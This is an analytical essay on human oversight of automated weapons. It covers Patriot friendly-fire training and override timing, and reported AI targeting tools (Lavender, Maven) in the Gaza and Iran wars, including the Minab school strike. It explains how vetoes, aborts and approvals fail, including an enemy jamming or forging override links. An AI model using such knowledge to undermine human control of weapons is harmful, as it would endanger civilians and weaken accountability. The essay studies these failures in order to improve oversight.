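Researchers could adapt the experiment to compare types of training, which it did not do. Some participants would practise with good suggestions only, others with unexplained failures, and others with failures and the cue that predicts them. All would then take the same test. If unexplained failures cause under-reliance, the people who practised with them should reject more good suggestions. The people who learned the cue should reject more poor suggestions, but no more good ones, if the cue helps.

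### One exercise from start to finish

Trainers could base an exercise on the loss of the Tornado, a case study in Gadsden and Outteridge's (2006) work on friendly fire. In this invented version, the crew of a battery in semi-automatic mode has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. A symbol shows an anti-radiation missile heading for the radar, and the computer recommends firing. The track is really a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

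Before the exercise, the crew learns from an intelligence briefing that the enemy has only one type of anti-radiation missile, which flies about twice as fast as this track. The crew can check the track's speed, send another IFF query or call the battalion. The chances below start from the proportions in the example of 100 alerts.

| Time | What the crew learns | Chance of a real missile |
|---|---|---|
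| 0 seconds | The computer has classified the track as a missile | 90% |
| 5 seconds | The track is close to the route home for friendly jets | 53% |
| 15 seconds | It is flying at half the expected speed | 11% |
| 40 seconds | One jet from tonight's raid is overdue | About 2% |

The speed check assumes that 1 in 10 real missiles and 9 in 10 friendly jets would appear to fly this slowly. The computer has already compared the speed with that of a very broad range of missiles. The crew learns something new by comparing it with that of the one missile the enemy is known to have. Another IFF query would add little, as in the real case.

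The battalion's answer is the best evidence because it comes from outside the radar. The table assumes the battalion is five times as likely to report an overdue jet when the track is a friendly aircraft as when it is a missile. The crew should now hold fire, keep watching the track and ask the battalion to try to reach the pilot.

Trainers should also run a version in which the missile is real. It starts the same way, but the speed matches that of the enemy's missile and every friendly jet has landed. The speed alone raises the chance of a real missile from 53 to 91 per cent, and the crew should fire before time runs out. If trainers used only the false alarm, crews might learn that holding fire is always the right answer.

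In the debrief, the instructor replays the exercise and pauses it at 5, 15 and 40 seconds. Crew members explain what they thought the track was and why before the instructor reveals the answer, so hindsight is less likely to change their account. Hawley and colleagues stress that feedback has to explain why a decision was right or wrong. A lieutenant who held fire on a hunch got the right result for a poor reason. A crew that could not reach the battalion and fired at the last moment may have made a defensible choice. But if the chance that the track was a missile was 11 per cent, firing was defensible only if letting a missile through would have been more than eight times as bad as shooting down the jet. The instructor should then ask whether the commander had made those priorities clear.

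The time allowed in the exercise matters too. The Ministry of Defence said the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, whereas Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than 10 seconds. With only 10 seconds, a crew would have no time to call the battalion, but a well-prepared crew would have asked about returning jets before the alert and would already know that one was overdue.

### Keeping practice from becoming a drill

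Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its training value after the same group has used it about three times, because trainees recognise it and start to "game" it. A crew might get very good at spotting the Tornado scenario but still miss a false track caused by radar interference. Trainers therefore need to vary the cause of the failure, the cue and the correct decision. The Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues add that trainers should treat the events of 2003 as examples of a wider class of failures.

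More practice is not enough if nobody explains the crew's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues observed that much of the training in air-defence units resembled "free play", in which soldiers worked through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback. The researchers wanted instructors who had recent experience of the job and could also teach.

The Army later developed a cheaper way to practise decisions. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program for new crew members. Its scenarios are set in the south-eastern United States and present soldiers with events that require a decision. Because the program does not simulate Patriot's classified features, units can use it without a secure simulator.

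Soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg rated their own understanding and skills before and after using the program. The ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six. But soldiers can become more confident without getting better at spotting false tracks, so Graves and colleagues have better evidence that soldiers found the program useful than that it improved their decisions in battle.

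Practising without the computer's identification might also help. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who warned that automated filtering can hide the information novices use to learn what different situations look like. It can also make them passive. In Patriot's manual identification mode, trainees could identify tracks themselves, and an instructor could then show them where the computer would have disagreed. This would teach them about their own mistakes as well as the machine's. But Hawley and colleagues left open whether crews need to begin in a less automated setting, and listed it as a subject for research.

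### Who may stop an engagement

In the exercise, the soldier who notices the cue may be the most junior person in the cabin. Training that soldier to spot false tracks achieves little if the officer does not listen. Airlines and military aviation deal with a similar problem through crew resource management, which trains crews to use everyone's information and skills. Hawley and colleagues suggest that air-defence crews may need something like it.

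The Army's 1987 Patriot manual made one of the two operators responsible for protecting friendly aircraft. An exercise could build on this by requiring that operator to challenge each shot beforehand, either by stating the best evidence that the track is friendly or by reporting that there is none. For a ballistic missile, the operator might have time for only one word.

Whether juniors speak up also depends on what their superiors reward. Before 2003 the Army emphasised early engagement and routine drills, so a soldier who interrupted a drill to question a track would probably have made the crew look worse. The reprimand proposed after the loss of the F-18 gave crews a reason to abort engagements, but fear of punishment could also lead them to abort good ones. The reforms Hawley lists include no reward for stopping an engagement. Commanders could create one by praising a well-reasoned challenge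 in an exercise, even when the track turns out to be a missile.

Hawley's model for a better culture is the high-reliability organisation, which does dangerous and unpredictable work with few serious failures. Examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study such organisations, found that they investigate near misses, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line operations. They also prepare to recover from errors and let the person with the most expertise make a decision, regardless of rank. In 2017, Hawley judged that Army Patriot units still did not meet this standard.

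These habits are sensible but may be hard to copy. Air traffic controllers handle real aircraft every day and soon learn whether their decisions worked, whereas a Patriot crew may go months without a real engagement. Some high-reliability organisations also had to develop subcultures that conflicted with their parent organisations, for example by putting reliable operations ahead of wider personnel policies. An Army that moves soldiers to new jobs every few years would struggle to do this. Because Weick and Sutcliffe started from organisations that had succeeded, their work cannot show how often others adopted the same habits and failed.

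Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They take the Vincennes disaster as evidence that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. After more than a decade of research, the Navy concluded that Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making and include whole teams as well as individuals. Crews therefore need both encouragement to rely on their own judgement and practice in using it together under pressure.

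### Recertification after an update

An operator's doubts can become outdated when the software changes. If an update stops Patriot from mistaking descending jets for missiles, a crew that still doubts those alerts may hesitate over a real missile. An update can also create a new weakness, and the crew may then trust the system in situations where it now fails.

Kahn and colleagues recommend requalifying users where the technology and its use make this appropriate. They contrast this with Tesla's December 2023 update to the driver-assistance software in two million cars, which was meant to discourage misuse of the Autosteer function. Drivers received a written summary that they could ignore, but no training or test.

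The Army trained its unit for the new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, but its evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for it than the Army's standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software still mostly ignored the human problems.

Israel's Patriot force had a stricter system, at least in 2006. Operators took periodic practical exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed automatically lost the right to serve on alert. American air traffic controllers had to repeat their on-the-job training whenever they moved to another centre, although experienced controllers could progress faster.

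A recertification test after an update should include tracks that the old software got wrong and the new software gets right, as well as any known new errors. Without the corrected tracks, the test might detect overtrust but miss doubts that are no longer justified. Failing the test also needs to have consequences. Commanders who are short of qualified crews will be tempted to pass everyone unless someone outside the unit sets the standard.

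### Failures that nobody has seen

One objection to such training is that the most dangerous failures are too rare or unexpected to train for. Hawley and colleagues take this seriously, citing the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who pointed out that trainers cannot simulate a fault they do not know about, and may not know how a system will behave even when they can predict the fault. Once they add a known fault to the course, it becomes routine.

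Ordinary experience will not solve the problem either. If a false missile symbol appears once in 1,000 shifts, a soldier who works 200 shifts has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. Simulators can show a soldier several in a day, but only of kinds the designers have thought of.

Hawley replies that specialists are bad at predicting when errors will happen but good at predicting what kind they will be. Patriot's failures in 2003 support his view, since they were rare in service but the Army's tests had already revealed the same kind of failure.

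Crews can also learn to recognise a contradiction without knowing its cause. A track that has lasted longer than any missile of its supposed type could fly is suspicious whether the fault lies in the software, the radar or the match between two tracks. Trainers can test this ability by saving some types of failure for the final assessment. If crews catch the failures they have practised but miss the new ones, they have learned only to spot particular failures.

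This would not help when a failure produces no contradiction or leaves crews no time to notice one. Hawley became less optimistic over the years. By 2017, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Commanders cannot count on training to make automatic mode safe when friendly aircraft share the sky and crews have only seconds to decide.

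## How operators veto, abort and shut down a weapon, and when it is too late

An override is any act by which a person prevents, changes or stops a machine's action. Each kind must be used within a limited time, which depends on the weapon, the speed of the target and how quickly an operator can work out what is happening after watching a screen with little activity.

### Where a person can step in

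| Control | What it stops | What it cannot recall | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time or target type | Attacks outside the limits | A mistaken attack inside the limits | Conditions change after the planning |
| Permission from a higher headquarters | Launches without permission | A missile fired with permission | The crew cannot get through, or the answer comes too late |
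| Approval by the crew | Any launch that nobody approves | A missile fired after approval | Operators approve out of habit, or too late |
| Veto | A launch the machine is about to make | A missile that has already left | Nobody acts in time, so the weapon fires |
| Abort in flight | One missile or drone | A hit that comes before the command | The link fails, or nobody notices the launch |
| Shutdown | All further launches | Missiles already in the air | The site loses its defence |

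Of these controls, only limits require nothing from the operator during an attack. Puscas describes limits on the weapon and its surroundings as complementary to control during use. An operator who can monitor the system and intervene is a safeguard if the attack does not go as planned.

### Limits set in advance

The Phalanx gun works within narrow settings and fires rounds that destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to anyone beyond the target. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they have tight settings, fire at munitions instead of people and give a human a chance to override them. Bode and Watts disagree because such limits can fail and the person at the console may be unable to intervene.

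Limiting the time a weapon spends in automatic mode is a simple way to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. If one friendly aircraft an hour crosses the defended area, a crew that leaves automatic mode on for ten hours exposes about ten aircraft to a possible mistake, while a crew that switches it on for ten minutes during a raid exposes, on average, one aircraft every six raids. The limit also forces somebody to reconsider whether the settings still suit the situation.

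Authorities can also limit who enters the area. In July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. According to Bode and Watts, the launch vehicle was operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Its crew probably had little information to help them tell an airliner from a military aircraft. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks, but its authorities had kept the airliner's route open. Closing the route would have protected Flight 17 even if the missile crew could not identify aircraft.

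### Permission from a higher headquarters

The US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire after the second shootdown in 2003. Under this arrangement, a battery needs permission from the controlling headquarters, which an Army liaison officer there passes on. The headquarters may know about friendly aircraft that the battery cannot identify, so its answer can be valuable evidence about the target as well as an order.

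The crew may not be able to get an answer, however. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, jamming or heavy network traffic kept the crew that shot down Flight 752 from reaching its superiors, and the crew fired anyway. Any rule that requires permission therefore needs to cover what the crew should do if nobody answers. Requiring the crew to hold fire would let an enemy disable the defence by jamming its radio, but allowing it to fire would remove the rule's protection when communications are at their worst.

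Commanders could divide the authority to fire by target type. A battery might be free to fire at missiles in self-defence but need permission to fire at aircraft. This would avoid delay when there is the least time to respond, but it depends on the machine classifying targets correctly. It would not have saved either of the jets that Patriot destroyed in 2003, because the computer had reported both as missiles.

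### When nobody acts

An attentive operator can prevent a launch by withholding approval in semi-automatic mode or by using a veto in automatic mode. If the operator is distracted, the weapon fires only in automatic mode.

Neither default is always safer, as the earlier example shows. About 17 per cent of the flagged tracks were hostile on the quiet day, compared with about 96 per cent during the heavy attack. Suppose that 100 flagged tracks appear on each day while nobody is paying attention.

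| Flagged tracks that nobody attends to | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day: 17 hostile, 83 friendly | 17 attackers get through | The system fires at 83 friendly aircraft |
| Heavy attack: 96 hostile, 4 friendly | 96 attackers get through | The system fires at 4 friendly aircraft |

When a unit chooses a mode, it is therefore applying the firing formula to the moments when nobody is watching. If it leaves the same mode on for both days, that mode is wrong for one of them, unless one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

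Bode and Watts argue that approval can turn into a time-limited veto when a system operates at machine speed. They are right that an operator with only a few seconds may do little more than go along with the machine. But the default still matters, because a semi-automatic system will not fire at an airliner if an inattentive operator does nothing.

Operators also need to know which default applies. The tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F-18 meant only to prepare the launchers. A display could reduce this risk by showing what the weapon will do instead of the name of the mode, for example "will fire in 8 seconds unless stopped". It should show the same warning before anyone gives an order that would start the countdown.

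### A time budget

In an invented example, a missile is flying towards a base at 700 metres per second. The radar detects it 21 kilometres away, 30 seconds before it would arrive. The interceptor has to meet it at least 3.5 kilometres from the base, which rules out the last 5 seconds. The interceptor needs another 5 seconds to fly that far, and the computer needs 6 seconds to process the track and prepare the launch, so the crew has at most 14 seconds to decide.

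time left for people = 30 − 5 − 5 − 6 = 14 seconds

If hills hide the missile until it is 10.5 kilometres away, it arrives in 15 seconds, and even a fully automatic system would fire a second too late. An earlier warning or a faster interceptor could solve this problem. Automatic fire works only if the radar detects the missile at least 11.2 kilometres away, and each second that a person needs to think adds 700 metres to that distance.

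The same calculation gives very different results for other speeds.

| Speed of the attacker | Time for people if detected at 21 km | Time for people if detected at 10.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s, about as fast as an airliner | 59 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 700 m/s | 14 seconds | −1 second |
| 1,700 m/s, roughly the threshold for a hypersonic weapon | −1 second | −7 seconds |

Requiring approval for every target could therefore be practical against a slow cruise missile but impossible against a hypersonic one, which supports the exception Cowen and Williams make for such cases.

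Using all of the available time may also leave none for a second shot. Suppose the crew in the first example fires at the 700-metre-per-second missile as soon as the computer is ready, 6 seconds after detection. If the interceptor also flies at 700 metres per second, it meets the missile 12 seconds later, 8.4 kilometres from the base. If it misses, the crew has 2 seconds to notice and fire again. If the crew spends more than 4 seconds deciding on the first shot, it will be too late for a second.

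If each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, two shots stop the missile 96 per cent of the time. A crew that thinks for the full 14 seconds has only one shot, so its chance of letting a real missile through rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Waiting may be worthwhile near an air corridor, where a few more seconds could reveal that the target is a friendly aircraft, but not if the crew has already ruled that out.

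### How fast real systems respond

Bode and Watts collected reported response times for some of the systems in their catalogue. These times generally run from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode.

| System | Reported response time |
|---|---|
| Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier FSC (close-in guns and missiles) | About 6 seconds |
| Tor-M1 (short-range missiles) | As little as 8 seconds |
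| S-400 (long-range missiles) | 9 to 10 seconds |

Like the rest of the catalogue, these figures are only indicative. The comparison is also rough because the Tor-M1 figure is measured from when the system identifies the target, not from when it detects it. Bode and Watts found no exact figure for Patriot.

They ask whether a person can meaningfully deliberate, and abort if necessary, within about six seconds. Almost certainly not, if the weapon fires as soon as it is ready. But a short response time does not by itself leave people less time. In the example, a machine that needed 10 seconds instead of 6 would leave the crew 10 seconds instead of 14. A fast machine could give its operator more time to decide if it waited until the last useful moment to fire, though the defenders might then lose the chance of a second shot.

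### Why people return to control slowly

An operator can use the 14 seconds in the example only if they already know roughly what is in the air. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to the Army Research Laboratory's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley understood the panic as the crew's scramble to regain control and work out what was happening.

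Vigilance declines when nothing happens for a long time. Hawley describes sustained vigilance as hard, stressful mental work, although the operator may seem to be doing nothing. Automation can also add to the work, because a more complex system has more parts to monitor. Puscas notes that researchers have seen problems with passive monitoring even among experienced air traffic controllers, so finding more conscientious soldiers is unlikely to solve the problem.

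An alarm can get an operator's attention quickly, but it cannot restore situation awareness, which psychologists divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. When a jet is returning, the operator can see its symbol at once. Understanding the symbol may require knowing that a raid is coming home and that one aircraft is late. Projecting what the jet will do requires a sense of where it has been heading and where it is likely to turn. An operator who has followed the raid for the past hour already knows much of this, while one who has just looked up must find it out.

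Suppose operators have 14 seconds to act, and the first needs 8 seconds to make a sound decision while the second needs 18. Only the first can use the controls properly. The second has the same screen and stop button, but must guess or let the default take effect. Hawley expects drivers of self-driving cars to have a similar problem if the car suddenly returns control to them while they are doing something else.

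Puscas describes several ways to keep operators involved. A UK Ministry of Defence report suggested interfaces that require operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies. Some designers use messages that prompt operators to check the system's status. The psychologist Mica Endsley told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks.

Endsley's point is a good test of the other proposals. Pressing a button every ten minutes shows only that the operator is awake. Asking which friendly aircraft are due back within the hour would probably be more useful, because the answer could help with the next decision. Even these questions would take effort away from other work, and they should stop during a heavy attack.

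Outside warning of an attack can also help. The Patriot crews at Al Udeid in 2025 knew that an attack was coming, so they did not have to stay fully alert for days in case one came. A commander with good intelligence can rest crews beforehand and bring them to full attention when the danger rises. This helps little in a surprise attack, or when a friendly jet appears on an otherwise quiet night.

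### Aborting an attack in flight

A Patriot crew can still abort a missile after launch, but the interceptor may be in the air for only 5 to 12 seconds, according to the time budget. In that time, someone has to notice the launch, recognise the mistake and send the abort command, and the missile has to receive it.

In some designs, the power to abort is the main human control. According to Bode and Watts, people involved in India's ballistic missile defence system have described it as so automated that it might need a person only to abort an interception. This is easier to justify for a system that fires only at ballistic missiles than for one that also fires at aircraft, because fewer friendly objects resemble ballistic missiles. Near an airport, the power to abort would be a poor substitute for requiring a person's approval before the system fires.

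A loitering munition can give its operator more time to stop an attack. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. The operator may have many minutes to reconsider while it circles, and a last opportunity during the dive. Some models, such as the American Switchblade, let the operator call off the attack during the approach. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, find and attack radars by themselves.

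Suppose a munition starts its dive 1,500 metres from the target and flies at 100 metres per second. It will hit in 15 seconds. If it needs 4 seconds to pull away safely, and the video and the abort command each take 1 second to arrive, the operator has 9 seconds. A child who runs into view after those 9 seconds will appear on the screen too late for the operator to abort safely. Operators who know this limit can look for people nearby before they start the dive and choose a longer approach when the surroundings are uncertain.

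The radio link may also fail during the dive, because hills and buildings are more likely to block the signal when the munition is low. An abort function that worked perfectly in a test over flat ground could therefore be much less reliable in a town.

Designers have to choose beforehand what a drone will do if it loses its link to the operator. It can carry on with the attack, but nobody can stop it if civilians arrive. It can circle and try to reconnect until its fuel or battery runs low. It can fly home along a stored route, as many surveillance drones do, but it may alarm friendly air defence crews who expected it somewhere else. It can land, which may give the enemy a working weapon, or destroy itself, which may endanger people below.

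What a drone should do when it loses its link depends on what it was doing at the time. If no one has approved a target, it should not attack. If it is 2 seconds from hitting an approved tank, turning away may be impossible or more dangerous than continuing. Operators need to know when the default changes, because a drone that would return home if it lost its link earlier in the flight may become impossible to recall near the end.

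### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The strongest argument against close human control comes from saturation attacks. Suppose 12 missiles must all be engaged within 30 seconds, and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 6 shots, so the defenders never fire at the other 6 missiles. An automatic system with enough interceptors could fire at all 12. If each missile that gets through kills several people, requiring separate approvals could lead to many more deaths than an occasional mistaken shot. Hawley accepts this argument for ballistic missiles, although he warns about using automatic mode around friendly aircraft.

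One solution is to approve a group of engagements together. A commander could authorise automatic fire at ballistic missiles from one direction for three minutes, while still approving all other engagements individually. The commander would make one decision instead of 12, and the authority would expire unless someone renewed it. The system would still rely on the classifier to tell a missile from an aircraft, so this approach would be risky if radar interference had already produced false tracks.

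Shutting down the whole system has a different drawback. If a radar takes two minutes to restart, a missile flying at 700 metres per second can cover 84 kilometres in that time. Shutting down may also leave the crew unable to steer or abort a missile already in the air, even one fired by mistake, because it switches off the equipment that communicates with the missile.

Shutting down is sometimes justified. Switching off the radar can protect a battery from an anti-radiation missile, although some of these missiles can store the location of the signal's source. A crew may also have to shut down a system that keeps producing false tracks. But designers should provide a separate control that stops new launches and leaves the radar, displays and missile links working. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby in 2003 worked this way, though reversing it was risky.

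An enemy may also attack the override. If a radio message can stop a weapon, an enemy who forges the message can stop it too. If the weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy only has to jam the radio to stop it. If it carries on without contact, jamming removes the operator's ability to stop it. Encryption and authentication make forgery much harder, but they do not prevent jamming.

Designers can reduce this problem by giving the crew a wired stop control close to the weapon and giving more distant commanders several independent links. They can also make permission to fire expire after a short time. If a headquarters has to renew that permission every three minutes, jamming cannot leave an automatic system firing all night, but a brief interruption will not disarm it immediately. A drone hundreds of kilometres away cannot have a wired control, so the choice of default matters more.

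Cowen and Williams propose "graceful degradation", meaning that a system should warn its operator and reduce its own automation as conditions get worse, before it fails. In their example, seaweed fouls the propeller of an unmanned boat, which then needs more engine power to hold its position. If the computer silently adds power until the engine reaches its limit, the operator learns of the problem only when the boat can no longer hold its position. A display that shows the rising load on the engine gives the operator time to step in.

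In air defence, a system could warn its crew about increasing interference or a growing number of tracks that appear and vanish, then prompt the commander to switch to semi-automatic mode. That would give the crew time to regain its understanding of the situation before it had to decide. But the system can warn only about problems it can measure. The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a display of the computer's status might have shown no fault.

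## AI targeting and intelligence tools in the wars in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew judges an object that its radar is tracking at that moment, and may have less than a minute to decide. Officers who plan air strikes often have longer, because many of their targets are buildings that an AI tool can propose days or weeks before anyone fires. But they have far more decisions to make. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas US forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. At an error rate of 1 per cent, about ten of those targets would have been mistakes.

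Waiting also usually does less harm in strike planning than in missile defence. An air-defence crew has to decide before a ballistic missile arrives, but a naval base will normally still be there the next day. A planner who is unsure about a building can therefore look for more evidence, unless the attack depends on surprise or the enemy is about to move something valuable.

A targeting tool's design parameters also differ from Patriot's. They include how old the data may be, which sources the tool uses, and the confidence level required to put a person or building on the target list. A reviewer who sees only a location and a label cannot judge any of these.

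### Three ways to approve a false target

An AI tool might list a building that is now a clinic as an arms depot, and a reviewer might approve the strike. People often confuse the three common explanations for such a mistake.

| | Automation bias | An order to accept the output | Bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | A recent photograph with ambulances outside | The same photograph | An old photograph from before the clinic opened, with no date |
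| Why the reviewer approves | The tool's label seems more reliable than the photograph | Orders are to approve every target above a certain score | Nothing on the screen looks wrong |
| Who could best have prevented it | The reviewer | The commander | The people who maintain the data |

Automation bias cannot explain a mistake when the reviewer had no evidence against the tool's label. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little if the mistake resulted from an order. If it resulted from bad data, more time would help only if the reviewer had another source to check.

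Kahn and colleagues make part of this distinction. They argue that people tend to blame the software for what is really human error, except where standing procedures tell operators to follow its recommendations uncritically. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is more concerned with what happens before the reviewer sees anything. She warns that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on that person draws attention away from how others prepared the data.

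### Lavender and the confidence threshold

Accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel used in the war in Gaza, disagree about which of these explanations applies. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Lavender identified suspected Hamas members as targets. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says +972 found that soldiers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If that means up to one in ten of the people listed were not militants, a list of 10,000 names could include up to 1,000 people who were not militants.

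The Israeli military denied this account in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which analysts had to examine independently. The denial does not show how carefully they did so. A database entry can work much like a recommendation if busy analysts treat it as sufficient evidence.

Later reporting put more emphasis on commanders. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

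An invented example shows why this level matters. A tool scores each person and puts everyone above a threshold on the target list. Reviewers then catch half of the wrong names and never reject a correct one.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Militants | 1,900 | 7,500 |
| People listed by mistake | 100 | 2,500 |
| Mistakes left after review | 50 | 1,250 |

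With the strict threshold, even reviewers who approved every name would let through only 100 mistakes, compared with 1,250 for fairly careful reviewers working with the loose one. But the strict threshold leaves out 5,600 militants whom the loose one would include. A commander who chooses between them is deciding how many people to endanger by mistake in order to find more militants, and a reviewer who checks one name at a time cannot undo that decision.

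Thresholds and haste are partly linked explanations, though, because the loose threshold produces five times as many names, which leaves the same reviewers a fifth of the time for each. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender only in a footnote that relies on one article, and +972 relied on anonymous soldiers. The available evidence makes it plausible that commanders' choices mattered more than reviewers' haste, but it does not show that reviewers were careful.

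### What the Maven Smart System does

The main American targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project to help analysts search large amounts of video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees objected, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Defense One. Maven now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

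The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that planners used Maven before and during the war with Iran to suggest targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Part of the system ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

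Maven's clearest advantage is speed. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using it needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first six days, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total reached 13,000 after a month, and Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

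It is less clear that Maven makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI there. The increase could have other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes, but it is a reason not to assume that faster analysis protects people.

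Speed can also distract commanders from whether a campaign is working. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former US official Steven Feldstein says that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. Commanders could make this mistake even if their trust in every proposed target were perfectly calibrated.

### How long reviewers have for each target

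General Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers:

time per target = number of reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

The table below is illustrative and assumes that each reviewer spends 12 hours only on reviewing targets. The figures are the total working time available for each target, which several reviewers may share. The team sizes of 20 and 2,000 are those Kahn and colleagues give for the two targeting operations, not the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran.

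| Reviewers | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 240 hours | 24 hours |

If an analyst and a lawyer both had to examine each target, each of the 20 reviewers would have about 7 minutes per target. The top row matters even for a large staff, because one person may have to give many of the approvals. The Washington Post reports that a three-star commander usually gives final approval. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each, which is less than the Patriot crew had before it fired at the Tornado.

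But a staff can review many targets before a war. If 20 people spent 30 such days on the first 1,000 targets, they could give each one more than 7 person-hours. Haste on the day therefore better explains mistakes about targets found during the fighting than mistakes about buildings that have been on a list for years, where the danger is that nobody checks them again.

Rechecking targets can be practical if reviewers know which ones to check. Suppose that comparing a target with recent images takes half an hour. Checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours, or 42 people working one 12-hour shift. If only 100 of the targets had a warning that their data was out of date, five people could check those in a shift. Reviewers would be doubting selectively, as a Patriot crew needs to, but this would work only if the warnings were reliable and commanders allowed time to act on them.

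### The school in Minab

On the first day, US forces struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. A preliminary Pentagon investigation reportedly found the United States at fault, and Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But by late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility.

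The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. American records still listed the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main target database, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA, which may help explain why this entry was so out of date.

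Other parts of the US government had better information. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. Investigators also found that the targeting staff had missed an analyst's note and that intelligence systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

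Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target. Even if someone had, the check may have been of little use, because a person who compared Maven's output with the same old database would have found that the two agreed.

CNN's sources describe warnings that the data was old, which suggests that a reviewer could have seen the problem. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Turkish outlet Harici adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list.

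If this is right, the people who approved the strike could see that the evidence was out of date, even if they could not see a school. Command policy, the second explanation, then matters as much as the failure to update the database. An unusually sceptical analyst might have objected, but would have needed a commander willing to delay the strike. However, the account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published findings that confirm or contradict it.

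### What is known about AI's part

Maven clearly helped US forces to strike so many places in one day, but it is not clear that it put the school on the target list. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades, and that it would be surprising if the site was not already among them. However, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been on an AI-generated target list, though it still describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

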